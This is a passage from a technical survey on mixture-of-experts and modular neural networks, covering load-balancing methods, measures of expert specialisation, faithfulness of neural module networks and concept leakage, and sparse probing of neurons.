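Gradient descent trains the experts that ran and adjusts the gate's weights for them. If expert 2 was more useful than expert 1, its weight rises. Experts 3 and 4 did not run, so this token does not train them. With *k* = 1 and softmax after selection, the only weight is always 1, so the gate gets no gradient from the error. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the logits before selecting, so that experts with slightly lower logits sometimes run. The output still jumps whenever the selection changes, but Shazeer and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in practice.

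### Keeping all the experts in use

Shazeer and colleagues saw the same runaway effect, with a few experts receiving more and more tokens. Imbalance also slows large models, whose experts sit on different chips, because the whole system has to wait for the busiest chip.

The common remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give the usual form:

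*L* = α · Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of tokens that expert *i* received, divided by its fair share, *P*ᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four tokens each go to two of four experts, so the fair share is two tokens per expert. If the experts receive 4, 3, 1 and 0 tokens, then *f* is 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With average scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the sum is 1.525, compared with 1 for even use. The penalty pushes expert 1's scores down the most, even on the tokens it handles best. A large α therefore makes predictions worse, but a small α allows collapse.

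Wang and colleagues removed the penalty and added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every batch, the bias falls by a fixed step, such as 0.001, for each overloaded expert and rises by the same step for each underloaded one. In the four-expert example, expert 2 leads expert 3 by 0.5. If the bias applies directly to the logits and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch, and expert 3 takes over after about 250 batches. The bias affects only which experts run. The weights in the sum still come from the original scores, so expert 3 would get a weight of 0.18.

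In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert received 4 percent more than an equal share under the bias method and 72 percent more under the auxiliary loss. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model that uses the bias method plus a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text.

Letting each expert pick its tokens would guarantee that every expert gets the same number, but Wang and colleagues show that it leaks information about later tokens. Whether an expert has room for a token depends on the tokens that follow, including those the model is supposed to predict. In a nine-layer model with 16 experts, the leak could exceed 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

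The balancing method also affects which information the gate uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that tokens' hidden states often share a large component, which would send them all to the same experts. They prove for a simplified model that a balancing loss makes the gate ignore this component. They found this effect in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a loss, but not in models that use the bias method.

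### How few experts run

Recent models run a small share of their experts on each token. The model in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses 4 of 128. According to Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, its 2025 model Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384, or 2.1 percent. The company's 2026 model card for *Kimi K3* lists 16 of 896, or 1.8 percent.

The share of parameters active per token is higher than the share of experts the gate selects, because attention and some other parts run on every token, and many models also have shared experts that the gate cannot switch off. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters per token (3.2 percent), and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion (3.7 percent). *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) gives 13 billion of 284 billion (4.6 percent) for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Developers can add experts without adding work per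 token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, and the same 33 billion active parameters.

These gates are highly selective, but a person still cannot follow a computation one module at a time. Kimi K3 has 92 mixture-of-experts layers, and each token passes through 16 experts per layer, or 1,472 in total. The gate in each layer chooses one of about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16 experts, and the layer returns a weighted sum of their outputs.

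### What the training rewards

| Method | What the gate bases its choice on | What keeps modules apart |
|---|---|---|
| Modular Networks | the layer's input | each example trains only its best-scoring selection, which stays fixed for many updates |
| Routing networks (best version) | the task label and the step | each task has its own gate |
| Top-k with auxiliary loss | the token's hidden state | a penalty on uneven use |
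| Top-k with bias | the token's hidden state | a bonus for underused experts in the selection |

None of these methods rewards a module for doing one thing that a person could understand. Modular Networks comes closest, because its gate tends to group inputs that produce similar activations in the network, but these groups may not match any human category. The gates in routing networks are rewarded for correct answers and, in the digit experiment, for reusing popular modules, which encourages a module to serve several tasks. Two of the methods reward equal use, which can make modules less coherent. Suppose a batch has 900 tokens of legal text and 100 of recipes, and each token goes to one of four experts. Equal use means 250 tokens each, so any expert that handles recipes must also handle at least 150 legal tokens. *RouterInterp* makes a similar argument about small batches, where the gate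 must spread a few topics over all the experts.

In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts according to each token's ID. Anyone with the formula can predict exactly which experts will run, but the formula does not depend on what the tokens mean, so an expert can be selective without its tokens being related in meaning.

An understandable division of the work might still emerge if it also gave the lowest error, but training may not find the best division. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, trained a gate and five experts together on handwritten digits, and the gate used only three of the experts. They then trained five experts on two digits each, fitted a gate to those experts, and used that gate to train a fresh set. The error on new images fell from 12 to 8 percent, so joint training had not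 found the better division. The better division split the digits evenly, but its pairs, such as 0 with 7 and 2 with 4, have no obvious theme, so a person could describe each expert only by listing its digits.

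## Whether modules come to match the tasks

A gate can pick exactly one module for every input and still divide the tasks badly among the modules. Suppose a network has four modules and four equally common tasks. After training, the gate sends task 1 to module 1, task 2 to module 2, and tasks 3 and 4 to module 4, so module 3 never runs. Mittal and colleagues give a similar case as their example of collapse.

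The L2 score that Whitney used is a perfect 1 here, because for every input one weight is 1 and the other three are 0, and √(1² + 0² + 0² + 0²) = 1. The score is calculated for one input at a time, so it cannot show that two tasks share a module or that one module is idle. Finding those faults requires comparing the gate's choices across many inputs and knowing which task each input belongs to.

### Measures that compare modules with tasks

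Mittal and colleagues define five measures that make this comparison. All five assume *R* modules and *R* tasks. The best score on each is 0. The share of the gate's weight that module *m* receives over all inputs is *p*(*m*). In the worked case, the four shares are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2.

Collapse-Worst looks only at the least used module:

1 − *R* · min *p*(*m*) = 1 − 4 × 0 = 1

Collapse-Avg adds up how far each module falls short of an equal share, 1/*R*. It multiplies the total by *R*/(*R* − 1), so that a network that uses a single module for everything scores 1. Only module 3 falls short here:

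4/3 × (0 + 0 + 1/4 + 0) ≈ 0.33

Inverse Mutual Information measures how much the choice of module reveals about the task. Before anyone looks at the gate, each task has a probability of 1/4. If module 1 runs, the task must be task 1, so its probability rises by a factor of 4, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The same goes for module 2 and task 2. If module 4 runs, the task could be 3 or 4, so the probability of each rises only to 1/2, which is 1 bit. The mutual information is the average over the four tasks, and the measure compares it with the maximum, log₂ *R*:

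(2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5 bits, and 1 − 1.5 / log₂ 4 = 0.25

Alignment measures the distance between a table of the gate's probabilities and the nearest table that pairs tasks and modules one to one. The gate's table has a row for each task and a column for each module, and each entry is the probability that the gate uses that module for that task. In the worked case, moving task 3 to module 3 would make the pairing perfect. This changes two entries by 1 each, out of a largest possible total change of 8, so the distance is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

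Adaptation measures how closely the use of the modules follows changes in how often the tasks occur. If the four tasks make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the inputs, the modules in the worked case receive 10, 20, 0 and 70 percent. Sorting both lists and adding up the differences gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The measure averages this sum over many random mixtures of tasks, which comes to 0.25 for the worked case if every mixture is equally likely.

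The table compares the worked case with four other gates, each with four tasks and four modules.

| Gate | L2 score (1 is best) | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Adaptation | Inverse Mutual Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a different module for each task | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the worked case | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| one module for everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
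| a random module for each input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1 |
| an even blend of all four | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1 |

The L2 score is the same for the first four gates, including one whose choices don't depend on the task. The collapse measures don't depend on the tasks either, so a random gate scores as well on them as a perfect one. Collapse-Worst is also the same whether one module is idle or three are. Alignment and Inverse Mutual Information compare modules with tasks, but they give total collapse and random choice the same score, so they have to be used with a collapse measure. Adaptation depends on the mixtures, and a random gate would score a perfect 0 if all tasks were equally common.

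All five measures require a correct list of tasks, which researchers have for artificial data but rarely for photographs or text. They also measure only the gate, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a module computes its task well, or by a method that a person could follow.

### The 2022 benchmark

To get a correct list, Mittal and colleagues generated their own data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the index of a rule. Each rule has its own pair of coefficients, so the result might be 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ under one rule and 0.5*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ under another. In a version for attention layers, the rule determines which two other tokens each token uses and how their information is combined. In a version for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, the rule determines how the network's memory changes at each step.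 The networks had to predict either the resulting number or just its sign.

The researchers compared four designs with about the same number of parameters:

- Monolithic: one network receives the numbers and the rule index.
- Modular: every module receives both and returns an answer and a confidence score. The scores, scaled to sum to 1, are the gate weights.
- Modular-op: the gate sees only the rule index, so the numbers cannot distract it.
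- GT-Modular ("ground truth"): the rule index sets the gate weights directly, so each module handles exactly one rule from the start.

The 20,000 or so models covered five rule counts, from 2 to 32, and five model sizes. Each setting had five random sets of rules, with five training runs for each set.

GT-Modular won most of the comparisons and learned fastest, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the Monolithic network often matched or beat it. The Modular network usually beat the Monolithic one by a small margin, but its collapse and specialisation scores were far from perfect and got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular-op collapsed less than Modular but specialised only slightly better, so including the numbers in the gate's input was only a small part of the problem.

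Mittal and colleagues also prove that, with enough capacity, a Monolithic network can compute anything the other designs can, and a Modular network can compute anything GT-Modular can. The networks with learned gates could therefore have represented the well-specialised solution, but gradient descent did not find it.

The benchmark tested plain training under simple conditions. The gates used soft selection with no penalty for uneven use, and all rules were linear and equally common. The supply of fresh data was unlimited, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each design. The results provide little evidence about gates trained with a penalty for uneven use, which Mittal and colleagues recommend testing.

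### When training separates the modules

Theorists have looked for the conditions under which modules specialise, mostly in networks simple enough that they can solve the equations of training.

Differences in learning speed can work against separation. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies linear networks in which fixed gates open a particular path for each task. A layer that lies on more paths receives corrections from more tasks, so it learns faster. In one example, a network must translate between ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, which makes 100 tasks. In the paper's equations, the speed factor of a hidden layer shared by all 100 tasks is 100 times that of a hidden layer reserved for one task. If a network contains both kinds of path, the shared one learns first and leaves little for the reserved ones to learn.

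Sharing was right in that example because all 100 tasks used the same underlying mapping. Once the network had trained on about 40 percent of the pairs of input and output, it could handle the rest without training on them. But the same race makes a network less likely to give each task its own module whenever the tasks have something in common. The analysis takes the gates as given, so it does not cover gates that learn alongside the modules.

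Separating tasks into modules helps when the tasks conflict. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, analysed data that falls into hidden clusters. Each cluster has its own function, and all clusters share one more function whose contributions cancel out overall. With two clusters, the correct answers might be *f*₁ + *g* in one and *f*₂ − *g* in the other. An ordinary network that treats the data as a whole gets opposite signals about *g*. They prove that such a network fails to detect the clusters and that a mixture of experts succeeds.

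Their proof follows the training through four stages:

1. The experts start with random weights, so each happens to fit some cluster slightly better than the others, and training enlarges these small advantages.
2. The gate learns, in a single large step, which experts suit which cluster.
3. The experts start again from new random weights and learn with the gate sorting the data.
4. A final step fits the experts' output weights.

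This setup gives the model more help than ordinary training does. It trains the parts in turn, changes the selection method halfway through, and assumes that the clusters are far enough apart for a linear gate to find them. The resulting experts also don't match the tasks one to one, because several experts can serve the same cluster, and each expert learns both its cluster's own function and the shared function *g*.

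A module also needs the right inputs. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied eight objects, each with a unique label and three two-way features, such as large or small and red or blue. A network can learn a rule about the features from four random examples 91 percent of the time, but it needs all eight objects to learn anything that depends on the labels. An ordinary deep linear network always mixed the two kinds of information. Giving each kind of output its own module was not enough if the module for the features still received the labels. That module learned the general rule only when it received the features alone and predicted only what depended on them.

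Jarvis and colleagues found the same pattern in a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and also classify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 categories. It named digits well in new images when the two tasks had separate layers, but the second task interfered with this ability when they shared layers. The researchers give the example of a module meant to learn to detect red. If many of the red things in its training pictures carry a Ferrari logo, the module will learn to use the logo. Whitney's eight operations avoided this problem because each function received only the list of numbers.

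The starting weights also matter. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses two neurons learning the same linear function. Each neuron's learning speed depends on √(4*s*² + λ²), where *s* is the strength of the relationship in the data and λ is the imbalance between the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, which stays constant during training. With *s* = 1, this expression is 2 for a balanced neuron (λ = 0) and about 2.8 for one with λ = 2. If the faster neuron finishes learning before the slower one has learned much, it represents the whole function alone. Otherwise the two share it. The same network trained on the same data can therefore end up specialised or entangled, depending on its starting weights. The theory concerns single neurons and has no gate, but gated modules also start from random weights and compete to reduce the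 same error.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, reached similar conclusions by experiment. In small networks with separate, sparsely connected parts, specialisation emerged only if the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and it was more likely if the network had few resources to spare. The 2021 preprint reports that networks with moderately high structural separation could have almost no functional separation. By this account, large networks with spare capacity would be poor candidates for specialisation, but results from such small networks may not carry over.

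### Tests on images

The failures seen with the artificial rules also occurred with ordinary image data. In the digit experiment, the gate made little or no use of two of its five experts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained a network with six experts on a mix of six kinds of clothing and six handwritten digits. One expert handled classes of both kinds, even though pictures of clothes and digits look nothing alike. When the researchers supplied a split that assigned two classes to each expert, the error fell from 15 to 10 percent.

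Krishnamurthy and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is an attentive gate, which compares its own internal result with that of every expert before it sets the weights. An ordinary gate sets them without access to the experts' results. The attentive gate therefore requires every expert to run during training, so the researchers later train an ordinary gate for the finished experts to save computation. The second remedy is a penalty that rises when the gate sends very different images to the same expert and falls when it sends them to different experts, with difference measured pixel by pixel.

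The remedies improved accuracy only a little. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary gate with 20 experts had an error of 46.0 percent. The entropy of its average weights, which measures how evenly it used the experts, was the same as if it had used two experts equally. The similarity penalty raised this to the equivalent of between two and three experts, and the error hardly changed, at 45.7 percent. A standard balancing penalty spread the work over the equivalent of 16 experts and raised the mutual information between expert and class from 0.97 to 4.18 bits, but the error also rose, to 48.3 percent. A division of labour can therefore look much better on the usual measures without making the network more accurate. The attentive gate with the balancing penalty had the lowest error, 44.7 percent.

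On an easier problem, balancing can produce experts that specialize by class. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) trained eight small experts to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. They penalized uneven use, and all the experts stayed in use. Most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts contributed broadly across classes. But accuracy was only about 0.3 points above that of an ordinary network, and the experts were thin layers on top of a large shared network that had already done most of the recognition.

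Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules and, without a separate gate, kept only the module with the strongest overall response to each image. One penalty discouraged modules from responding with similar strength to the same image, and another discouraged uneven use of the modules across a batch. Training used class labels only in the ordinary classification error. On 100 classes of photographs, the mutual information between class and module was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network divided the same way. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.8 percent. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

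These modules are still less specialised than those in the worked case. The largest possible value with four modules is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the network reached 47 percent of the maximum, compared with 75 percent in the worked case. The modules were used almost equally often, so 47 percent means that the images of a typical class were divided between the equivalent of about two modules.

However, specialisation did not decline as the number of modules grew. It was 46 percent of the maximum with four modules, 43 percent with eight and 47 percent with 16. Accuracy fell by about one point, while the accuracy of a comparison network with a learned gate fell from 57.6 to 51.0 percent. The decline that Mittal and colleagues saw with more rules may therefore depend on how the network chooses its modules, although Rossigneux and Haroun changed only the number of modules and kept the number of classes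 fixed.

Rossigneux and Haroun also tested whether the modules mattered for the classes they seemed to specialise in. They assigned each class to the module that handled it most often, then ablated the modules one at a time. Accuracy fell by 22.4 points on a module's own classes and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0 points. This gap is weak evidence of specialisation, because the ordinary network had a gap of 10.6 points in the same layer, with only 0.036 of mutual information. In the next layer the competition made a clear difference, with a gap of 18.2 points against 6.8 in the ordinary network. Even there, removing a module lowered accuracy on the other classes by 9.2 points, so the result is not a clean double dissociation.

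In another version, all four modules stayed active during training, with the same two penalties. The modules came to prefer recognisable groups of classes, but each had learned to rely on the others, so accuracy fell when only the preferred module ran.

Most of these experiments judge modules against human categories, but a different division of the data may work better for a network. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained networks to compress and redraw 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared part compressed each sketch, and a gate chose which of several small experts redrew it. The error was 16.6 when the researchers assigned one expert to each of the five categories. It fell to 15.7 when the gate learned its own division among seven experts, with penalties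 for uncertain choices and uneven use of the experts.

Part of this gain may come from the two extra experts, but the learned division also made sense visually. Cats drawn as a simple face went to the expert for faces. With 23 experts, separate ones handled horizontal pencils, vertical pencils and pencils at other angles. Nikolic and colleagues also found that an expert learns more easily when its inputs are alike. A single network had an error of 24.0 when it trained on all five categories together, and an average error of 18.4 when it trained on one category at a time with the same number of sketches.

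The result seems to contradict that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose hand-made split beat the learned one. The two experiments differ in the task, since redrawing a sketch depends more on its shape than on its name, and in the training, since the digit experiment used no penalties. Even with the penalties, about half of the available experts stayed inactive in the sketch experiments. A person looking at the sketches can easily name the expert for horizontal pencils. But a measure that compared the experts with the five original categories would count that expert as redundant with the other pencil experts. It would also lower the gate's score for sending a cat to the face expert, although that choice helped the model redraw the cat.

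## Whether a named module does what its name says

People named the experts in the sketch experiment only after looking at the drawings that each one handled. Designers can also choose the names first, creating modules called "find" or "count" that a program connects differently for each input. The program then serves as an explanation of the answer, but the explanation is true only if every module does what its name says.

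### From a question to a network

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design for answering questions about pictures. A standard grammar parser reduces the question to its main words and the relations between them. Fixed rules then turn these into a layout, which specifies which modules to run and how to connect them. The layout acts as a gate with hard selection.

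Take the question "How many black dogs are there?" and a picture of a black dog, a white dog and a cat. In later versions of the design, a separate detector first draws a box around each object. The layout is count(filter[black](find[dogs])), and the network runs it from the inside out:

1. The find module receives the word "dogs" and gives each box a probability of containing a dog, such as 0.95 for the black dog, 0.90 for the white dog and 0.05 for the cat.
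2. The filter module receives these probabilities and the word "black", and lowers the probability of every box that isn't black. The three values become 0.93, 0.04 and 0.01.
3. The count module adds them up. The total is 0.98, so the answer is one.

A person can check each step by looking at the boxes it selected. But the training data contain only pictures, questions and answers, with no labels for the steps. Andreas and colleagues call the names of individual modules "a notational convenience". The module for cats starts out no better at detecting cats than at detecting couches, and learns its behaviour from errors in the final answers.

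A follow-up by Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, also trained the choice of layout. For each question, the system scores several candidate layouts and runs one of them. Reinforcement learning then favours layouts that give the correct answer a high probability.

The 2015 network answered 90.6 percent of questions about coloured shapes correctly, compared with 63 percent for always guessing the more common answer. When trained only on shorter questions, it did just as well on questions that needed six modules. On photographs, however, the modules alone scored 42.7 percent, less than the 48.8 percent scored by a language network that read the question without seeing the picture. The full system combined the modules with a similar language network and scored 54.8 percent, so its answers came partly from outside the modules.

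### Comparing each output with the name

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured whether modules are faithful, meaning that their outputs match what a person would expect from their names, in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. Before that, researchers had mostly judged modules' outputs by looking at a few examples. One of the networks in the study judged whether statements such as "All the dogs are black" were true of a pair of photographs. The researchers gave it the correct layout of modules for each statement, so that any errors would come from the modules.

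For 536 statements, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. A module's box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with an expert's box. The researchers scored the modules by F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector's boxes did not always fit the objects.

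The network judged 71.2 percent of the statements correctly, almost as many as an ordinary network without modules (71.7 percent), but its modules scored only 0.11. Across all examples, about 7 percent of the boxes they selected were correct. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the network still counted three objects correctly. The test is strict, since a box that narrowly misses the overlap threshold counts as an error. But when the researchers penalised only selected boxes that missed the experts' boxes entirely, the score was still 0.25.

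### How the steps can be wrong and the answer right

Suppose the find module gives the black dog a probability of 0.98 and both other animals nearly zero. It then performs the filter's function as well as its own, so the filter has nothing left to remove and the count is still one. The error on the final answer is the same as before, so training does not favor a network whose find module finds all the dogs. Blended modules have the same identification problem.

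More data of the same kind may not help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such failures, known as reasoning shortcuts, to symmetries in the training constraints. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and its only feedback is that each pair of images must add up to 3. If it reads every digit *d* as 3 − *d*, it takes a 0 for a 3 and a 1 for a 2, but every sum is still correct. A pair with a different total would expose the mistake. For example, the network would read 0 and 1 as 3 and 2, which add up to 5 instead of 1.

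A module can take over other modules' work if it has spare capacity. The most flexible count module that Subramanian and colleagues tested received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could learn to recognise black dogs by itself. The final error then did little to correct the find and filter modules. A simpler count module just adds up the probabilities, so training can correct a wrong count only by correcting the modules before it. Using the simpler module raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.28.

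Work also shifts to another module when the layout lacks a module for a step. A question about the longest touchdown in a football report requires picking the largest number. Without a module for that, the find module has to select only the longest touchdown instead of all the touchdowns.

Some modules receive information they are not supposed to have. In the phrase "red car", the network's representation of "car" already reflects the word "red", because the language model beneath the modules mixes information between words. The find module can then select only red cars instead of all cars. In one example, it selected no llamas, probably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas in the picture were eating.

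Information can also leak through outputs that look like simple scores. Much of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, in which one module scores named concepts, such as "black wings", and a second module predicts the answer from those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it predict "male". Suppose young players on one team score 0.7 and those on another 0.9. A person would read both scores as "young", but the second module can use the difference to tell the teams apart. Leakage does not directly reduce accuracy, so it is hard to detect.

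Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information. A score *Ĉ* leaks information about the answer *Y* if it reveals more about the answer than the true concept label *C* does:

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

A find module outputs a probability for each of 36 boxes per photograph, so its output can carry more such signals than a single score could.

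### What constraints repair and what they cost

Subramanian and colleagues tried several constraints on the network for photographs. They replaced the flexible count module with simpler ones, hid from each module the words it was not supposed to use, and pretrained the find and filter modules on other questions for which they had labelled boxes.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | F1 of all modules | F1 of find |
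|---|---|---|---|
| flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| count that adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| count that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| the same, with other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| the same, with pretraining only | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| the same, with both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The best version lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and reached about half of the highest possible score. That score is an average, and individual scores varied widely. The find module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 on safety pins. The relocate module moves from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue, and its score fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

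A second network answered questions about written passages. The researchers measured how far each module's output departed from the correct words, so lower scores are better. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates with labels that simple rules extracted from the text lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing accuracy. Some versions included a module that could answer a question in one step, without using the others. Removing it improved the score from 9.5 to 6.9 but reduced the F1 of the answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

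Faithful modules might also handle new combinations of steps better, but the evidence is mixed. When the passage network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervising its modules raised its answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. In similar tests on photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

Labels for intermediate steps are expensive, so in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) paired questions that share a step, such as "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?". Instead of using labels, they penalised any difference between the find module's outputs for the two questions during training. On their set of questions about passages, the modules' deviation from the correct words fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to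 73.5.

Constraining only some kinds of question still leaves shortcuts. Gupta and colleagues ran a smaller test with questions about the longest event, the shortest event and the number of events. The deviation was 110.4 without pairs and 99.2 when only the "longest" and counting questions were paired. The find module could satisfy the penalty by selecting the longest event for both questions in a pair. Pairing all three kinds of question lowered the deviation to 25.9.

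Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, supervised the steps more directly. Early in training, each module receives the correct output of the previous step, and later it increasingly receives the output the previous module actually produced. A further loss compares each module's output with the correct one. But correct outputs were not available for every module, and the researchers checked the intermediate steps only by looking at examples. A few labels may be enough in some cases. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that comparing each input with a handful of labelled examples worked well against reasoning shortcuts.

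*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models, which also reduce leakage through scores by passing on only yes or no for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that strictly preventing leakage makes a model less accurate when the named concepts do not cover the task. For example, a model without a concept for "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends some leakage, as long as the answers improve when a person corrects the scores. A person still can't reconstruct the model's reasoning from its scores alone, though Espinosa Zarlenga points out that incomplete concepts cause this problem even without leakage.

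The strictest constraint is not to train the modules on the final answers at all. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes successors to module networks, such as ViperGPT and VisProg, in which a language model writes a program that calls pre-built modules. A module that is never trained on the final answers cannot learn to do another module's work, but it also cannot learn from mistakes in those answers.

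### Experts with assigned roles

Researchers have also assigned roles to the modules in mixtures of experts. *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of input, such as a film's poster and its plot summary, to predict the film's genre. One expert covers information found only in the poster, and another covers information found only in the plot summary. A "redundancy" expert covers information found in both, and a "synergy" expert covers information that emerges only from the combination. A gate blends the four predictions.

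All four experts receive both inputs, so an extra loss keeps them to their roles. During training, the program replaces the poster or the plot with random numbers and measures how each expert's prediction changes. The plot expert's prediction should change when the plot is replaced but not when the poster is. The synergy expert's prediction should change in both cases, and the redundancy expert's in neither. These conditions define the roles loosely, since an expert that made the same prediction for every film would fully satisfy the redundancy condition.

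*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to individual words and image patches. It estimated the synergy of a word and a patch by comparing an expert's outputs given both, each alone and neither. If these outputs are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the synergy is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. Removing the highest-ranked pairs harmed the predictions more than removing random pairs, so the network depends on these pairs, but the other experts may use them too.

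In a second study, *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) asked whether such roles produce faithful explanations. They suspected that experts with different roles still represent their inputs similarly. They measured this overlap with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two experts' representations over a batch of inputs and ranges from 0 to 1. If each expert produced a single number per input, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two experts' numbers. They then added a penalty on overlap to the training loss, in three versions, and left the architecture and the gate unchanged.

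Faithfulness means something different here than in the 2020 test. An attribution method ranks the input features by their importance to the prediction. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top features should lower the prediction more than removing random ones. With the CKA penalty, the gap between these two drops grew from 13.2 to 29.1 on screenshots of mobile apps, from 3.3 to 8.8 on hospital records and from 20.4 to 24.7 on films. Average accuracy stayed within two points of the original network's.

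Separating the experts therefore improved the explanations, but less overlap did not always mean a larger improvement. On films, one penalty cut the overlap from 0.155 to 0.002 and another only to 0.124, but the gaps were almost equal, at 24.8 and 24.7. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on this gap in validation data, which gave the penalized networks an advantage over the original.

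Roles alone did not help. On the app screenshots, the gap was 16.5 with neither roles nor the CKA penalty, 13.2 with roles only, 17.5 with the penalty only, and 29.1 with both.

The most direct test of the roles used artificial data in which the researchers knew whether the answer depended on one input, on either or on the combination. The gate gave the expert with the matching role 16 to 31 percent of the weight without the penalty and 27 to 42 percent with it, compared with 25 percent in an even split among the four experts. Most of the weight therefore still went to experts with other roles. These weights measure only how the gate distributes weight among the experts. Kim and colleagues did not check whether each expert's output matched its role, although Subramanian and colleagues had done so for find and filter.

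## How to measure entanglement inside a network

The L2 score and the collapse measures evaluate only the gate, so a network can score perfectly on them even if every neuron inside an expert responds to unrelated phrases. Researchers therefore also need measures for neurons and for directions in activation space, most of which work on ordinary networks as well as modular ones. These measures define entanglement differently, so a network can score well on one and badly on another.

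### Predicting a concept from a few neurons

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a text is French, from a network's activations. A probe that uses thousands of neurons can show that the activations contain this information, but not how the network stores it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits each probe to at most *k* neurons. At *k* = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best separates French from other text.

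For small *k*, they could find the best set of neurons exactly. For larger *k*, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this until *k* were left. They scored each probe on new text:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 of 100 texts are French, and a probe labels 12 texts as French, 9 of them correctly. Precision is 9/12 = 0.75, recall is 9/10 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.82.

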